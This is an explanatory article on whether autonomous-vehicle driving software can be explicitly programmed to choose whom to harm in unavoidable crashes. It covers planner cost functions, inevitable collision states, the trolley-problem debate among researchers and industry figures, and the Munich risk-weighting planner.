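# Whether autonomous driving software can be explicitly programmed to choose whom to harm in an unavoidable crash

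## How driving software picks a path, and what makes a crash unavoidable

An autonomous car's driving software turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration without a human driver. Sometimes the car will be unable to avoid a crash, and its path then determines only what it hits, how fast, and whom that injures. A human driver would react on the spot, but Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that an automated car's reaction comes from logic that someone coded months or years earlier. For more than a decade, engineers and philosophers have argued about whether that logic can include a rule that ranks people or groups, through a priority list or weights, to decide whom to harm in an unavoidable crash.

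Much of the debate is about what a rule for choosing whom to harm should contain. A more basic question is whether engineers can write such a rule, make a car follow it, and show before the car goes on the road that it will. The answer depends on how the software normally picks a path, because a car about to crash runs the same programs as a car pulling away from a traffic light, unless someone has built a separate emergency routine.

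### One planning cycle

Driving software works in a loop. Cameras, radar and other sensors take readings, and perception programs turn the readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. Prediction programs estimate where each object will be over the next few seconds. A program called the planner then proposes a set of trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, usually covering the next few seconds. The planner selects one, and a controller turns the beginning of it into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop repeats several times a second with new sensor data, so the car rarely drives a trajectory to its end.

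FrenetiX, an open-source planner, is a typical example. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes how it computes an overall route and then keeps replanning short trajectories along it. It discards trajectories that are unsafe or physically impossible and picks the remaining one with the lowest score on a formula supplied by the user. The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) checks safety by comparing the car's position on each trajectory with the predicted position of every obstacle at the same instant, for example 0.1 seconds ahead, and discards any trajectory on which the two overlap.

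All of this relies on estimates. Sensors have limited range, parked vehicles hide people, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last readings, as Roff (2018) stresses in *The folly of trolleys*. The usual remedy is to replan often. A prediction for three seconds ahead may be poor, but the car will replace it long before then.

### Costs and constraints

The planner scores each trajectory with a formula called a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Most cost functions are weighted sums. The one in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), for example, adds up terms for lack of progress, departure from a target speed and driving backwards, among others, each multiplied by a positive weight. A hard constraint, by contrast, is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be allowed, regardless of its score.

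Suppose a van has stopped half in the car's lane. The planner scores each of three trajectories from 0 to 10 for discomfort, delay and closeness to other objects, with discomfort counting double.

| Trajectory | Discomfort (×2) | Delay (×1) | Closeness (×1) | Cost | Overlaps an object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stop behind the van | 6 | 8 | 1 | 21 | No |
| Move left and pass the van | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | No |
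| Carry straight on | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

On cost alone, the car would drive into the van, since that trajectory has the lowest cost, 10. A hard constraint against overlapping any object rules it out, so the car passes on the left at a cost of 11. If a programmer raises the weight on closeness from 1 to 4, passing costs 29 and stopping costs 24, so the car stops. Changing that one number changes what the car does without anyone writing a rule about vans.

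Suppose instead that the van pulls out too late for the car to stop, and a cyclist occupies the space on the left. All three trajectories now overlap something, so the hard constraint rejects them all and gives the planner no reason to prefer one to another. The engineers must have decided in advance what the car does next. They might supply a fallback, such as the one described in *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which halts the vehicle when the planner cannot find an optimal trajectory in time. Or they might turn the constraint into a cost. The racing-car planner in *Motion Planning and Control for Multi Vehicle Autonomous Racing at High Speeds* (2022) gives each trajectory a collision coefficient, from 0 for touching nothing to 1 for violating the safety margin around an obstacle, and adds it to the trajectory's cost. Assigning costs to collisions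 lets a planner compare them, and a rule on whom to harm would most naturally be part of those costs.

### Written logic and learned driving

In the planners described so far, people wrote the decision logic in code, choosing the terms, the weights and the order of the checks. The Chinese technology company Baidu built an industrial planner of this type for its Apollo platform. According to *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), it had run on dozens of vehicles and covered about 68,000 kilometres in testing by May 2018.

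People can write emergency logic in the same way. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, present theirs as a chart of states. The car first attempts an evasive manoeuvre. If that succeeds, it returns to normal driving. If it fails or times out, the car switches to limiting the damage. In 1,880 simulated encounters at a T-junction, evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and reduced the mean remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. Engineers can change the order of priorities in such a chart by editing it directly.

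A learned driving model is a neural network whose driving behaviour comes from training on data or simulated practice, so it has no such file. Its designers write the training objective and much else, but they do not write the decision logic. In reinforcement learning, the method Roff describes, the engineer specifies a reward or cost signal, and the system learns over many trials which actions tend to earn the reward.

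In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six research models that turn camera images into trajectories. They edited real street scenes to insert a pedestrian or a stationary car at a point the vehicle would reach in half a second to two seconds, then compared each model's plan with and without the object to isolate its reaction. Most of the models barely reacted. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and about 62% of those plans were still unsafe. The researchers then gave another of the models, ReCogDrive, brief extra training on edited scenes. It began to brake hard even though nobody had written an instruction to brake, and it did so even for kinds of object absent from that training and in unedited scenes.

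### When every trajectory ends in a collision

Robotics has a precise concept for the situation with the van and the cyclist, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter what trajectory it follows. A crash is unavoidable once the car has entered such a state, even if it isn't touching anything yet. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall.

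A car at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Under hard braking at 8 m/s², the figure that Theodoridis and colleagues used to identify collisions that braking could not prevent, the car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h, before adding any time for sensing and computing. A car may be able to swerve around something it cannot stop for, but it then has to avoid other obstacles too. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) shows that a robot able to escape each of two obstacles separately may be unable to escape both, because getting clear of one puts it in the way of the other. Software that checked obstacles one at a time would miss collisions of this kind.

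One might hope that a car with good enough sensors would never enter such a state. Fraichard tested that hope on generous terms. He assumed no hardware failures, no software bugs and no perception errors, and still concluded that nobody can guarantee the absence of collisions among moving obstacles, because the car needs to know what the others will do and not only where they are. He goes through the available ways of modelling their future:

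- A planner can assume one future path for each obstacle. Its guarantee then lapses as soon as somebody does something else.
- It can allow for every path an obstacle could physically take. The region the obstacle might occupy then grows until it covers the whole road, and every state counts as an inevitable collision state, including that of a car driving perfectly well.
- It can assign probabilities. This is what most autonomous vehicles did when he wrote, and it lets the planner reduce the risk of collision but never rule collision out.

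Fraichard proposes a weaker guarantee. A car can be built to ensure that it will be standing still if a collision happens. This is useful, but it does not protect the car in Goodall's example, which is already stopped at a red light with other vehicles on every side when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete knowledge of the scene and negligible reaction time, the car could not escape.

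Whether a crash was unavoidable is also easier to establish afterwards than at the time. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) presents a method for finding when a collision became unavoidable. The method uses the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles to compute whether any evasive trajectory existed within the limits of tyre grip, and assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted. A car in traffic has only the predictions described above for where those vehicles will go in the next three seconds.

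### Trolley cases

Public discussion of these crashes usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in philosophy about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a trolley case for a car as one in which the car must take one of two actions and the consequences of each are known in advance. Each action also distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither can satisfy the interests of all of them. In an example the paper takes from Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, the car can continue and kill five pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger.

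An unavoidable crash does not always involve a choice between people, as a trolley case does. If LaValle's vehicle in front of the wall is carrying one person, there is no one else's safety to weigh against theirs. Goodall's best-known example is closer to a trolley case. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swings back but otherwise causes a severe crash for both. The bus is unlikely to swing back. The car may not even be in an inevitable collision state, since that depends on what the bus driver does next.

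Roff adds that a car makes a series of decisions, each based on updated probabilities, rather than one decision at one moment. Keeling accepts that real collisions involve risk, and he does not want trolley cases fed into crash software. He instead defends trolley cases as a way to find out which features of an action matter morally.

### Three meanings of "programmed to choose"

"Programmed to choose whom to harm" can refer to a stated ranking. Goodall proposed starting with widely accepted rules: prefer injury to death, prefer property damage to injury, and give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. The first two rules rank outcomes, while the third ranks people by putting pedestrians and cyclists ahead of people in cars. Most readers think of ranking people when they hear that a car is programmed to choose whom to hit.

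It can also refer to numerical weights on risk, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner adds each person's weighted risk to the cost of a trajectory, using formulas like those researchers have published. Such code doesn't specify a victim, but the weights help determine which trajectory the planner chooses, just as the weight on closeness determined the choice between stopping behind the van and passing it.

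Finally, choosing whom to harm can refer to a tendency acquired in training. Goodall suggested producing one deliberately by having people rate how ethical the outcomes of recorded and simulated crashes were, then training a neural network on the ratings. Such tendencies also appear unintentionally. For four of the six models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, the safety score improved by more than one percentage point almost only when the object in the road was a car rather than a pedestrian. It would be odd to call this difference a choice, and odder to call it explicit programming, but it would affect who gets hurt on a real road.

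Whether a car can be programmed to choose may therefore depend on which meaning is used. A ranking takes minutes to write, but the car then has a fraction of a second to recognise which group each person belongs to. Weights avoid this sorting but require usable estimates of probability and injury. A trained tendency exists whether or not anyone wanted it, and is hard to identify.

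## The view that no workable rule can be written

Some sceptics think that no amount of work would produce a usable rule on whom to harm. They rely on several premises, which different people hold for different reasons, and a good reply to one often does not answer the others.

### Rule lists have gaps and conflicts

Engineers tend to begin by telling a system what to do in each circumstance, and Goodall uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show how such rules can fail. Rewritten for cars, the first law forbids a vehicle to injure anyone or let anyone come to harm through inaction. A computer would apply this literally. Hard braking can give passengers whiplash, so the car could not brake hard even to avoid a collision. It might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk of injury. If an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane and every response,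 including doing nothing, would lead to an injury, the law forbids them all.

A programmer could amend the law to permit whiplash when it prevents something worse, but would then have to define "worse". Goodall thinks such amendments are close to futile, because cars keep encountering freak accidents, new road designs and upgrades to their own systems. Each amendment also requires someone to settle a moral question with complete authority. A bus, for example, might be empty or carry three passengers, who might be adults or children, and a rule that doesn't cover every possibility has a gap.

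An instruction to minimise total damage has no such gaps, because it puts a number on every outcome. Goodall objects to the results instead. If the programmer measures damage in money, the car hits the cheaper of two vehicles. If the programmer measures injury, it hits the vehicle with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than the one who isn't. People who paid for protection become the targets. Many people would find these choices unfair, even though the software would be working as written.

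Goodall concludes that there is no obvious way to encode human morals effectively, but he still recommends writing rules. He proposes his short list of agreed priorities as a first phase, which he considered feasible with the technology of 2014. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should "brake and evade". This default gives the software an action to take even though the list is incomplete. The action may be a bad one, and how often that happens depends on how the emergency logic performs in situations its designers did not foresee.

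### A sequence of uncertain decisions

Roff's objection would apply even to a perfect list. She expects autonomous cars to run on something like a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a system that must act repeatedly on incomplete information. Because a car's sensors detect only part of the road, the software assigns a probability to each state the road might be in and updates these probabilities as new readings arrive. This set of probabilities is called a belief. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy earns the most total reward over all future steps, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

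Suppose a car is approaching a parked van and starts with a 10% probability that a pedestrian is standing behind it. The camera picks up a moving shadow. Such a shadow appears 80% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when nobody is, so the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

and the car eases off. In the next reading there is no shadow. The same calculation brings the probability down to about 16%, and the car picks up a little speed. If a pedestrian then steps out and the car hits them, nobody can point to the cycle in which it decided to do so. Each action was a reasonable response to the probability at the time, whereas a trolley case contains a single decision.

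Roff also argues that a system that learns from rewards would have to go through trolley-like situations hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and somebody would have to specify the right answer beforehand. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Philosophers have not agreed on the right answer to the trolley problem, so in her view there is no objective to optimize mathematically. She adds that even extensive training would guarantee nothing in a real trolley case, because such a case is always an outlier.

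This argument is strong against a rule that applies only once the software detects a dilemma, but weaker against a ranking that applies all the time. A POMDP needs a reward for every state, including states where the car has hit a cyclist and states where it has hit a wall. Somebody has to set those values, directly or through a formula, and can do so while philosophers still disagree. Roff herself accepts that engineers must find a way to prioritise conflicting objectives, and she wants people to question them about the objectives they choose.

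### Nobody knows who will die until the crash is over

The American lawyers Murphy and Rubenstein (2016) argued in *Why Autonomous Cars Aren't Hit by the Trolley Problem* that no car will ever be "programmed to kill", because whether anyone will die is known only after a crash. In their view, there are too many variables beforehand, so the software can only look for the least dangerous action at that moment.

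They are right that the car cannot know, but a rule doesn't need it to. It can rank paths by how likely each is to kill someone. Nor does uncertainty put thought experiments out of reach. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a trolley case in which pulling the switch has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. Keeling makes the reply formal with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car has a set $\mathcal{A}$ of available actions and is unsure which of several possible worlds $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n$ it is in. In one of them, say, the pedestrian steps out, and in another the pedestrian stays on the kerb. It should take the action

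$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\, u(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the outcome of action $a$ in world $\omega_i$, $u$ is the moral value of that outcome, and $cr$ is the car's degree of belief that $\omega_i$ is the actual world. Keeling's point is that trolley cases bear only on $u$. Sensors and prediction supply $cr$, and there's no use in calculating expected value before anyone has settled what is valuable.

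In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) finds it unclear whether principles made for known outcomes still apply under uncertainty about whether a collision is unavoidable and what each action would lead to. The answer seems to depend on the principle. "Fewer deaths are better" easily becomes "fewer expected deaths are better", but "never kill one person to save five" is harder to adapt. Every manoeuvre in traffic has some chance of killing someone, and the principle includes no threshold for an acceptable chance, so a programmer would have to invent one.

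### What people in the industry have said

Engineers have mostly treated the subject as a distraction. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, called the importance of the trolley problem an illusion when he wrote for Stanford CIS (2015), a research centre on internet law, though he saw that interest in it was growing. Journalists, regulators and academics had asked him "who to kill" more than any other question, and a working group he belonged to had briefly listed the problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

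Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said in a December 2015 talk that Google's cars could not weigh a convict against a nun because they did not know who a pedestrian was, according to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*. He also said that the engineers had built the system to work hardest at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. Urmson was therefore describing a ranking of groups even though he refused to rank individuals. Murphy and Rubenstein cite the same order in their article denying that cars follow specific human-provided rules.

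The most detailed argument came from Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the division of Google's parent company Alphabet that ran the project in 2016. According to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*, Chatham said that the cars had never encountered such a case, and that encountering one would usually mean a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Even then, he said, the answer would almost always be to "slam on the brakes", because the system detects what is directly ahead with much more confidence than what is to the side, and controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving.

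Other statements from the same period suggest the opposite. According to a Guardian editorial archived by News Sniffer, a Mercedes-Benz executive said in October that self-driving cars would choose passengers' lives over bystanders'. An example in a Google patent, which the cycling site road.cc quotes from the trade publication Autonews, assigns a "risk magnitude" of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to a head-on crash with another car, and 5,000 to being hit by a truck that is blocking the car's view. Autonews noted that Google used the figures only to demonstrate the method. Still, they show that engineers at the company wrote down how much worse one collision is than another.

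In August 2026 David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, went further than Chatham. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Autonomous cars will never choose who must live and die"), from the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports that he calls the trolley problem a myth because an autonomous car should in theory never end up in a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The site responds "Vraiment?" ("Really?"), and its scepticism is fair, because Fraichard's work on collisions among moving obstacles rules out any such guarantee. Twohig's claim would be easier to defend if he meant only that a cautious car will rarely cause such a situation itself.

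Rarity is a poor reason for having no rule. Himmelreich rejects this reason, although he is sympathetic to the sceptics and suspects that a car in a real crash would seldom have enough control to choose. Over enough driving, rare situations are certain to occur, and the software will do something in them whether or not anyone planned it. Chatham's advice to brake is more useful because it is a plan. But it is also a rule, and an easy one to write, so it supports the claim that one simple rule is better than complicated ones and hardly supports the claim that no rule is possible.

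That claim is open to dispute. Goodall argued that at highway speeds braking combined with swerving is often more effective than braking alone, and the T-junction simulations by Arab and colleagues support this. Neither the argument nor the simulations resolve Chatham's worry about what the car can see to the side. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) object for a different reason. They argue that autonomous cars already distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, and that a heuristic such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of how that risk should be distributed.

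### Written logic and neural networks

Himmelreich also argues from how engineers build the software. He distinguishes top-down design, in which people implement principles that steer the system directly, from bottom-up design, in which the system learns its behaviour, for example with a neural network. A trolley case requires an explicit decision, perhaps drawn from a general principle, so it fits the top-down approach. Because neural networks have become prominent in artificial intelligence, Himmelreich sees a risk that philosophers are writing answers for a kind of software that engineers no longer make. Murphy and Rubenstein state outright that machine learning prevents programmers from creating a rule such as always swerving away from ten pedestrians when the car can hit one instead.

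Even ordinary driving is hard to reduce to explicit rules. Himmelreich points out that people know what "slow down" means near a pedestrian crossing, but the right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that time of day. He thinks engineers are unlikely to succeed at specifying such driving strategies from the top down. If they can't write rules for approaching a crossing, they are even less likely to be able to write them for a collision there.

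Basl and Behrends say programmers can train the system instead, and they compare this with training a dog. Nobody can wire a dog's brain by hand to make it sit, so the trainer arranges situations in which the dog sits and rewards it. Similarly, to make a learning system hit one person rather than five, programmers would put such scenarios into the training data and mark the preferred response, although they say this is not the only method.

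They then imagine two programmers arguing about how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One wants half, because those cases matter so much. The other wants none, because the extra crash training could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right and both want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave unavoidable crashes out of the training and accept a car that may, in a very rare case, veer into five people instead of one.

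All this applies only where a neural network chooses the path. Basl and Behrends make a weaker claim, that machine learning is at least central to the systems that detect objects. A car can recognise a cyclist with a neural network and still select its trajectory with a cost function that people wrote, as the planners described earlier do. Programmers can edit that function directly, but they cannot directly edit how a path is chosen in a model trained end to end, where errors in the final driving action are used to adjust every part of the network. Experiments are needed to show whether programmers can get a ranking into such a model by other means.

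### Keeling's answer

Keeling calls this objection the Impossible Deliberation Argument. The argument is that answers based on trolley cases depend on the car following explicit rules, but that cars typically use learned behaviour instead and so cannot deliberate in the way those answers require.

Keeling concedes that the argument is decisive against one use of trolley cases, as inputs to what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which return the actions that the car may perform. The philosopher Derek Leben, for example, proposed that a car should compare everyone's chance of survival under each action and pick the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. Suppose that carrying on gives a pedestrian a 20% chance of survival and the passenger 99%, while swerving gives the pedestrian 99% and the passenger 60%. The lowest chances are 20% and 60%, so the car swerves. Keeling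 objects that a real car may not be certain how many people are involved, let alone what their chances are, and that the algorithm needs a top-down design.

He defends a different use, drawing on utilitarian ethics' distinction between a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which is what explains why an action is right or wrong. A utilitarian can believe that actions are right because of the good they produce and still advise people not to calculate it, since people who simply act with gratitude and kindness may produce more good. Basl and Behrends's programmers are in much the same position, because their criterion is the number of lives saved, but the procedure that best serves it contains no instruction about crash dilemmas.

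On this view, trolley cases help to find the criterion. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby autonomous car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If minimizing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The example is useful even if no car ever faces this situation. Keeling compares it to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but helps physicists understand real ones.

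Philosophers, engineers and others affected would use such findings in what Keeling calls value-sensitive design, working through the ethical implications of technical decisions as they make them. His reply defends the use of trolley cases but will partly disappoint anyone who hoped to program them. An engineer who accepts that doing harm is worse than allowing it still doesn't know how much worse, or how a planner would recognise the difference between two trajectories that both end in a collision. Someone has to turn the finding into instructions for the software, and most of the sceptics' practical objections apply to that step.

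The concession may also be broader than necessary. Keeling defines top-down design as following rules that can be written in first-order logic, a formal language for definite statements about objects and their properties, and contrasts it with a network that has no explicit rules. A weighted cost function fits neither description. People write it, so they can read and change it, but it handles probabilities and applies without first classifying a situation as a dilemma.

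### Which premises can be tested

Several of the sceptics' premises are predictions about machines, so they can be tested. Engineers can measure whether sensors and prediction programs identify the people at risk in time for the car to act, and whether braking in lane does less harm than steering. They can train a network on crash dilemmas and check whether it follows the intended ranking and whether its ordinary driving gets worse. They can check Goodall's claim about gaps against records of how emergency rules worked when something unexpected happened. A single unavoidable crash involving a properly working car would refute Twohig's claim.

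No experiment will settle what counts as a choice. Two people could read the same code and crash log and still disagree. One might follow Roff and see a long series of small adjustments, none of them a decision about a victim, while the other saw a decision that the engineers made when they set the reward. Murphy and Rubenstein's denial that cars are "programmed to kill" likewise depends on whether the phrase covers knowingly giving one person a higher chance of dying than another. An engineer can still test whether changing a number in the reward or the cost function changes whom the car hits, without resolving that dispute.

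## The view that the choice can be coded as weights on risk

Other researchers answer the sceptics by writing the code. A planner already scores every trajectory, so they include in the score how likely the trajectory is to injure each person, and how badly. The planner makes the same calculation when it overtakes a bicycle on a quiet road as half a second before a crash. A rule on whom to harm is then a few weights by which the planner multiplies people's risks.

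### Severity times probability

Goodall doubted that anyone could encode human morals well, but his 2014 paper also contains a simple formula for choosing between crashes. A trajectory $X$ has several possible outcomes $x$, and the car adds up the severity $s$ of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\, P(x \mid X)$$

The car takes the trajectory with the lowest total. Goodall had in mind cases such as the bus that veers into the car's lane on a bridge. He gives no figures, so suppose that a severe crash counts as 10 for each vehicle involved and a moderate crash as 4, and that the bus has a 10% chance of returning to its own lane in time.

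- Swerving off the bridge means a severe crash for the car alone, which costs 10.
- Hitting the bus head-on means a moderate crash for both vehicles, which costs 8.
- Squeezing past on the right costs nothing if the bus swings back and 20 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

The car therefore hits the bus. It would try to squeeze past only if the bus had more than a 60% chance of swinging back. The choice changes if the programmer counts people instead of vehicles. The car has one occupant and the bus has 20, and even a head-on crash has a severity of only 1 for each person on the bus. Hitting the bus then scores 24 for harm and squeezing past scores at least 27, so the car drives off the bridge with its passenger, which scores lower than either. Goodall thought the hardest technical part was listing the outcomes and estimating their probabilities, and the hardest moral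 part was defining the severity function.

Goodall proposed introducing such software in three phases. The first would use the short list of agreed priorities, such as preferring injury to death, with a numerical safety measure to break ties. He suggested starting with the value-of-life estimates that doctors use, for instance in choosing who receives an organ transplant. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on the standard and publish it, so that manufacturers could not secretly favour their own passengers. In the second phase, a neural network trained on people's ethical ratings of crashes would handle cases that the rules did not settle, while the rules would still limit what it could do. In the third, software would translate the network's decisions into language that people could check. Goodall wanted this phase because a network's bias towards the car's own occupants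 might otherwise go unnoticed until somebody found it in years of crash statistics.

### Crashes as a problem of risk management

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argued that engineers should handle crash decisions the way other industries manage dangerous technology. If a nuclear reactor has a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, a risk analyst records an expected loss of one life and compares it with the cost of a safety improvement. A car can evaluate a lane change in the same way, by multiplying the probability of a crash by the harm it would cause.

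His example is the Google patent that assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. In the patent, a car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and moving to the left lane would give it a better view. The probability that a pedestrian runs into the road and is hit is 0.001%, so this danger counts 1 against the move. A collision with a car coming up from behind in the left lane has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so it counts 3. All the crash risks together come to 6.5. If the car is planning to turn right at the light, the inconvenience of being in the wrong lane counts another 50. Such a formula weighs a person's safety against a detour without anyone having to state how much risk to a person would justify avoiding one.

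Goodall sees two main advantages in weighting risks. Investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and engineers can adjust it, both of which are much harder with a neural network. The method also always yields an action, whereas strict rules may yield none when two of them conflict.

He makes the second point against J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, who proposed in 2015 to combine costs with constraints. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes their software as repeatedly planning a short distance ahead and minimising a cost made up of path-following, passenger comfort and traffic law. Obstacle avoidance and the limit on how quickly the car can change its controls are constraints that the plan has to satisfy. According to Goodall, the car gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and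 cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects.

Goodall objects that a car programmed with rules may act recklessly to keep one. Suppose the car can brake and have a low-speed collision with another vehicle, or accelerate, with a 1% chance of missing the vehicle and a 99% chance of a high-speed collision. A rule against hitting vehicles would make the car accelerate, because only that action might satisfy the rule. If the low-speed collision has a severity of 20 and the high-speed one 100, multiplying severity by probability gives 20 for braking and 99 for accelerating, so a car that minimises this figure brakes.

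Goodall lists several problems with risk management. One comes from a second patent, in which an automated car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The automated car moves towards the small car because a crash with it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars will have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though no one asked either group. Goodall also doubts that risk should count in simple proportion to probability. If it did, a 1% chance of death for each of 100 people would be exactly as bad as certain death for one. He would have the weight given to a life rise more steeply as death becomes more certain. Rescuers, for example, spend far more on trapped miners than anyone spends on preventing an average mining death.

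### How the Munich planner estimates risk

The most complete version of this approach comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and they published it with its code in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner follows the usual planning cycle but calculates a risk for every road user on every trajectory.

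The planner first generates many trajectories from the car's current position. A neural network then predicts the most likely path of each other road user, with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it to account for possible deviations. The planner calculates the probability $p$ of a collision at each moment from the overlap between this distribution and the car's planned position.

It also needs the harm $H$ that the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation starts with how abruptly the crash would change each party's velocity. For party 1 in a collision with party 2, the planner works out the speed $u$ of one relative to the other, and the two masses determine how much of it party 1 has to absorb:

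$$u = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2\,v_1 v_2 \cos\alpha}, \qquad \Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,u$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The planner converts this change into harm with a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near 1:

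$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = c_1\,\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0$$

Geisslinger and his co-authors fitted the coefficients $c$ to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The coefficient $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is struck. $H$ approximates the probability of an injury that doctors class as at least serious. The formula has no input for age, sex or any other personal characteristic, and it does not include property damage. It does not show how well a car could estimate harm in the moments before a crash.

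The planner multiplies $p$ by $H$ to get a person's risk at each moment, then records the highest value along the trajectory. It doesn't add the values together, because that would count the same possible collision many times.

### What the planner does when nothing is safe

The planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity before it compares their costs. The first level contains valid trajectories, the second contains those whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum acceptable risk $R_{\max}$, the third contains those that lead to a collision, and the fourth contains those that the car physically cannot drive. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories.

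In ordinary traffic, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed $R_{\max}$ and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The planner considers trajectories above the limit only when none within it is available. In the case of the van and the cyclist, where a hard constraint rejected every trajectory, the Munich planner would drop to the level of trajectories that end in a collision and could still compare them.

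The comparison changes at that point. Among valid trajectories, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. Once there are none, comfort and progress no longer count and the planner looks only at risk:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Each $J$ is a principle for distributing risk and each $w$ is the weight that somebody has given it. With $n$ road users, where $R_i$ is the risk to person $i$ and $H_i$ the harm that person would suffer in a collision, the four terms are

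$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks, and a high value means that some people bear much more risk than others. $J_M$ measures the worst injury that anybody could suffer, however unlikely. Because that would make the car extremely cautious, the exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks the term. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.25.

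The responsibility term, $J_R$, reduces the weight of a person's risk by a share $r_i$, between 0 and just under 1, if that person helped to create the danger. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach while obeying traffic law, and a collision outside a cyclist's area counts as the cyclist's responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles also receive a small share however well they behave, in proportion to the danger their vehicle's mass creates. The Munich researchers admit that the term is crude, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

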